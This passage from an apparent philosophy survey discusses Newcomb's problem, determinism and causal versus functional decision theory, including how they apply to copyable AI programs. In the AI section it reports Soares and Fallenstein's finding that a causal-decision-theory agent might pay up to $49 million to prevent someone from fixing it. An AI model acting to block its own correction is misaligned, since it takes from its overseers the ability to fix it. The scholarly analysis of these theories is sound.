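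This explains the jump, but it will reassure only people who already accept the second assumption. Others may treat the jump as a reason to reject that assumption. Kment must also give up the general dominance principle behind two-boxing, although he argues that Ahmed's bet refutes that principle anyway.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to justify declining Ahmed's bet with fewer drawbacks. They say you should give no weight to an outcome if you know that bringing it about would require breaking the laws of nature. In their example, Simone is a determinist who is 99% confident of some claim about the past. A bet on the claim wins her a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the claim is true, it and the laws determine that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10,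 or $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson exclude the outcome in which she wins the car and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, which leaves a certain loss of $10, so Simone should refuse.

A determinist who faces the boxes knows that some outcomes would break a law of nature, but usually can't rule any out because she doesn't know which ones, so two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. It is less clear how to treat a predictor that is certain to be right. Sandgren and Williamson mention an oracle who tells you that you will not survive tomorrow's battle and a God who has foreordained that you will lose a bet, but they decline to say whether you must ignore the outcomes in which you survive or win. If you ignore the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If you keep them, two-boxing is better. Their theory therefore allows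 either answer to Sobel's question. They hope it can recommend two-boxing in every version of the problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it can.

Kment also offers a counterexample. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising your arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Leaving it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could lawfully lead to a win or a loss, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes no outcomes and favors raising your arm, as CDT does. But if you raise your arm, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If you leave it down, P is true, so you win if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance. The rule removes only whole outcomes, so it can't exclude the one impossible way of winning by raising your arm, which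 is for P to be true.

### Is a determined agent choosing at all?

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, reviewed Ahmed's book in 2016 and defended the bet that Ahmed thinks absurd. In the version he discusses, you are highly confident of a deterministic law but not certain of it. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives his reasoning. If the law holds, one of your apparent options is impossible for you, though you do not know which, so you are not really facing a decision. You should therefore think only about the case in which the law is false. Both acts are open in that case, and raising your arm is better whether P is true or not. (Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, notes that Joyce's view is more nuanced, and concerns what makes something a genuine Newcomb problem.)

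This is very close to the case of the sealed door. In both cases only one option is open and you can't tell which, so you have nothing to decide. But Sobel's agent is sure that one door is sealed and can only wait and hope, while Joyce's agent has some credence that both acts are open and chooses on that basis.

Whether Sobel would have treated Suzie like the person between the doors depends on what kind of determinism she believes in. In *Puzzles for the Will*, he argued that free will is compatible with some kinds of determinism and incompatible with others. On the weaker kind, every state of the world has an earlier state as its cause, but the causes need not reach far back. An act might have a cause half a minute earlier, which has a cause a quarter of a minute before that, and so on, with every cause in the series falling within the minute before the act. You could then have done otherwise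 without any difference in the more distant past. Fischer complains that hardly anyone means this by determinism. On the stronger kind, every state has a cause at every earlier time, and Sobel thought this incompatible with free will if the past and the laws would also have been the same whatever you did. Suzie believes that her act had a determining cause at every past time. If she also believes that the past and the laws would have been the same whatever she did, then by Sobel's standards she has no decision to make, and the bet does not test CDT.

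Kment doubts that determinism takes away the decision, since the facts might determine what you do by determining that you genuinely decide to do it. He also argues that Joyce's method goes wrong when you bet on determinism itself. Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. One bet pays $1 million if it is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1 million if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. If you ignore the case in which determinism is true, you will take the second bet because it pays a dollar more. That seems a serious problem for the idea that you can set aside possibilities in which you have no choice.

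### Betting on the laws as well

Elga's argument shows how hard it is for a causal decision theorist to treat both the past and the laws sensibly. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think more likely than not. In the first problem, you affirm D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about speaking the truth. Obviously you should affirm D, but CDT with Lewis's conditionals recommends denying it. If D is true and you are about to deny it, then affirming it would have taken a small miracle, which would have made D false. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) observe in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that CDT with these conditionals requires you to deny Newtonian physics however confident of it you are.

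In the second problem, H is the claim that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, together with D, implies that you now raise your hand. You would greatly like H to be true, but you would also slightly prefer to keep your hand down. You can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so keeping your hand down is the dominant choice. It corresponds to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H in place of the million.

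Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it scores each act by its expected value on the supposition that you do it. EDT and the usual versions of CDT score acts this way. R(X) is the probability of X on the supposition that you raise your hand, and K(X) is its probability on the supposition that you keep it down.

- To recommend affirming D, a theory needs R(D) > K(not D).
- If D is true and you raise your hand, H is true, so R(H) ≥ R(D).
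- If H is true and you keep your hand down, D is false, so K(not D) ≥ K(H).

It follows that R(H) > K(H). If you care enough about H, the theory then implies that you should raise your hand in the second problem, which is one-boxing. Elga, a causal decision theorist, does not say which assumption to reject.

Kment's theory does not recommend taking both boxes in the second problem, and it does not always recommend affirming D in the first. Suppose you are 60% confident that D is true and settles that you will deny it, 10% confident that D is true and settles that you will affirm it, and 30% confident that D is false and both acts are open. To assess affirming D, you drop the first possibility, which leaves a 1/4 chance of speaking truly. To assess denying it, you drop the second, which leaves a 1/3 chance. So you should deny D even though you are 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds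 this plausible on reflection, but the result is surprising for a theory meant to give the right verdicts about bets on the laws.

Fusco defends CDT by questioning whether you would bring the same credences to both problems. Your beliefs about D's prediction depend partly on what you expect to do, and the prizes on offer can reasonably change what you expect to do. You may become confident in the first problem that you will raise your hand, and therefore that D predicts you will, but confident in the second that you will keep it down. Your credences when you act would then differ between the problems, so Elga's inequalities would no longer apply to a single set of credences. If someone makes both offers at once, you add up the payoffs. With $1,000 for keeping your hand down and $2,000 for being right about D, you can raise your hand and expect the $2,000. If being right about D pays only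 $100, you keep your hand down and take the $1,000.

This helps CDT with the bet on the laws but does not help with Ahmed's bet on the past, where raising your arm pays $9 more whatever you expect to do. Even so, Fusco sees the approach as close to Joyce's. One of your acts may be impossible, but you can choose which one you will have good reason to think impossible, by becoming confident that you will do the other. Like Joyce, Fusco suspects that an agent who could not do even that would not really be facing a decision.

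## How does the question arise for AI agents that can be copied or predicted?

A deterministic computer program's code and inputs fix what it will do, so anyone who has both can find out by running it. This is one reason writers on AI safety took up Newcomb's problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. They expect AI systems to deal frequently with people and programs that act on predictions of the systems' behavior.

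### A predictor that runs the program first

Suppose a deterministic program has to choose between one box and two. On Monday the predictor copies its code and the exact inputs it will receive on Tuesday, runs the copy, and stocks the closed box according to what the copy chooses. On Tuesday the original program runs on the same inputs and makes its choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. But a cosmic ray could strike one and change its answer. Similarly, a fault on Monday could have made the copy give the wrong answer.

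If a predictor runs a copy of a program, the two runs are guaranteed to agree only if neither machine malfunctions. Because a malfunction is possible, the predictor could have been wrong, so it is not necessarily correct. It is still inerrant if no fault ever occurs, and it is certainly correct if the program is certain that no fault occurred this time.

Still, this predictor differs from a fortune-teller who happens never to be wrong. It seemed you could prove the fortune-teller wrong by changing your mind. The program can't prove its predictor wrong this way, because any change of mind that its code and inputs produce on Tuesday also happened in Monday's run. The predictor can err only if a machine malfunctions or the code or inputs differ slightly between the two runs.

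That makes the program's situation similar to that of Sobel's person between two doors, who is sure that one is sealed and so has nothing to decide. A defender of two-boxing could reply that the program can do either act in the ordinary sense, since it would take both boxes if its calculations favored doing so. Without a reply like this, Sobel's argument for taking both boxes would not apply to the program.

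### Choosing what a function returns

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a computation that may also take place elsewhere. He and Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT) along the same lines. An agent who follows it asks what would happen if the function it is computing returned one answer or the other. If F is that function, the formula for CDT becomes:

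Value of A = Σ Cr(F returns A □→ O) × V(O)

CDT has "you do A" where FDT has "F returns A". Suppose the program takes one box on Tuesday and finds the million. The two theories disagree about what would have happened if it had taken both:

| | Monday's run | Tuesday's run | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box, as before | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

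Now suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a fault reversed Monday's answer. FDT values taking one box at $999,999.999 and taking both at $1,000.001, so it recommends taking one. CDT still values taking both at $1,000 more than taking one, because the predictor has already settled what is in the closed box.

EDT gives the same values as FDT here, but the two theories differ on Nozick's example of a son who may have inherited a gene that inclines its bearers to scholarship. The gene does not compute the son's decision, so FDT, like CDT, permits him to become a scholar. Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from such cases. Under FDT, the difference is that the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent's decision function returns, while the gene does not.

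Yudkowsky also discusses a version of the problem from Gardner in which the box contains a large number, and you get the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected you to take one box. Gardner said that no act of will can make a number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that we can't change our own decisions either. He thinks we can only determine them, and that we can in the same sense determine an outcome that is "already fixed". A two-boxer will object that the program's calculation on Tuesday determines its act by causing it, but causes nothing on Monday.

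### Supposing that the function returns something else

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If F returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

Schwarz, who defends CDT and had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the gap can be filled in the way they need. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. By that standard, if F returned "both boxes", the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

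Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had found a concrete form of this trouble in a related theory that evaluates options by searching for proofs. Their example can be adapted to the boxes by imagining a program that always takes both. You can prove that it never takes one box, so you can also prove that if it takes one box, it gets any sum you like. The theory may therefore recommend taking one box for a bad reason. They report that the error does not arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice, but they do not think this settles how to reason about such cases.

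Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain that CDT requires us to change the agent's act while holding fixed what its decision function returns, which is like imagining a working calculator that gives the wrong sum. Schwarz replies that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if you took one box, they suppose that your decision process leads you to take one box. For the program, this means supposing that Tuesday's code or inputs differ slightly from Monday's, which is possible even if the program is certain that they don't. CDT therefore seems more defensible here, since it requires supposing only a possibility with zero credence, while FDT requires supposing an impossibility.

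### Is it Monday or Tuesday?

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that CDT itself recommends taking one box against a nearly perfect predictor. He thinks a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the chooser's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too and cannot tell that it is not the real chooser. Anyone deciding between the boxes might therefore be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

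The program is in this position, because it gets the same inputs on both days. Let q be its credence that it is Monday's copy, and suppose that it cares only about how much money the original gets. If it is the copy, taking one box adds $1,000,000. If it is the original, taking both adds $1,000. CDT then recommends one box whenever

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which holds if q is above about 0.1%. With two runs that the program can't tell apart, a credence of one half seems natural.

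The argument does not work if the program wants money only for its own run. It also fails if the predictor deduces the answer from the code without running it, because then there is no copy that the program might be. FDT recommends one box in all these cases. Neal grants that someone might think his scenario breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. He recommends both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is only fairly accurate. On his view, accuracy matters only because very high accuracy requires a simulation.

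### Changing the program before the prediction

A follower of CDT has a reason to become a one-boxer if it can do so early enough. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions that they cannot later reconsider. A resolution to take one box, made before the predictor examines you, causes the predictor to put in the million, so CDT recommends making one. Our program should likewise rewrite itself as a one-boxer on Sunday if it can. If it doesn't, CDT still recommends taking both boxes on Tuesday.

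According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory that advises its followers to abandon it is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. But the two recommendations rest on the same principle, and they differ because the program can still influence what goes into the box on Sunday but not on Tuesday.

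Soares and Fallenstein show that such an agent cannot protect itself from everyone by rewriting its code. In their example, a researcher already has an AI agent's original code and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse.

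If the agent changed itself to refuse payment, the researcher could predict that change from the old code and would not release the virus. But CDT treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what the agent does now. An agent that expects the researcher to predict payment also expects the virus, and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. It therefore leaves itself unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to prevent someone from fixing it.

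### If two-boxers are rational, why are they poor?

If the predictor never errs, every one-boxer ends up richer than every two-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument for FDT mainly on results like this. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky, in stating their reply, compares the predictor to a superintelligence that pays people to believe that the sky is green.

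Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could reward a bad decision theory, for example by paying only agents who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they say Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you decide, not to how you decide it. They call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in it, and say they know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

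*Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, mocks the causal side through an expert on avoiding electric shocks. He keeps sticking his fingers into special outlets that shock only such experts, not children, animals or freshmen.

Schwarz argues that which theory does better depends on how you measure success. If both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, you get $1,000 more by following CDT than by following FDT, which tells you to leave the $1,000 behind. A commenter on his post objected that if the predictor is guaranteed to be right, a follower of CDT will never see a full box. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors that can err. If the predictor is certain to be right, no agent ever takes both boxes and gets the million, so a defender of two-boxing can only compare what an agent got with what it would have got from the same boxes by choosing differently.

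Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to compare theories by what would happen if someone enforced each across a population. With the boxes, the result seems to depend on when the enforcement began. One-boxers would end up $999,000 ahead if it began before the prediction, and two-boxers would end up $1,000 ahead if it began afterward. So this measure would not settle the dispute unless both sides first agreed on the timing.

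Yudkowsky and Soares give a stronger example, in which an agent following CDT turns down a good offer. Death, who predicts perfectly, will be waiting for you tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, whichever you decide to visit. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin that gives you a 50% chance of escaping. Suppose you value your life at $1 million and don't mind which city you visit. If your credence that Death will be in Damascus is q, then under CDT your chance of survival is 1 − q if you go there and q if you go to Aleppo. One of these is at least 50%, so CDT recommends not buying the coin, even though you are certain to die without it.

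Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT goes wrong in such cases. Sobel thought the similar Samarra problem had no answer because no choice holds up on reflection. Buying the coin would not hold up either, because once you had decided to buy it, CDT would rate going straight to one of the cities as at least as likely to save you, and a dollar cheaper. But it is hard to believe there is no answer when one option offers an even chance of survival and the others offer none.

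Schwarz separates the question of how to choose from the question of what kind of agent to build. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in our world if they followed FDT, but he would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. A critic quoted in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* denies that decision theory is about how to program an AI at all. The reply there is that this wins the argument by definition. What kind of agent to build may well be the more urgent question for an AI designer, but answering it does not show that Sobel was wrong about how to choose.

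Sobel had already argued against a theory similar to FDT. In *Taking Chances*, which includes a chapter called "Maximising and prospering", he criticizes the philosopher David Gauthier's attempt to revise the idea that rational agents maximize. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among those who explored similar ideas before them, and Schwarz finds that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal.

There is no sign that Sobel influenced the work on AI. *Timeless Decision Theory*, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and *Functional Decision Theory* do not list him in their references. The nearest link is that Soares and Fallenstein cite *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, which cites Sobel's "Infallible Predictors". Schwarz mentions Sobel in his criticism of FDT, but only as one of several philosophers who define an act's expected utility by what would happen if you did it. The AI writers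 seem to have come to the question of a perfect predictor by thinking about programs that others can copy and run.
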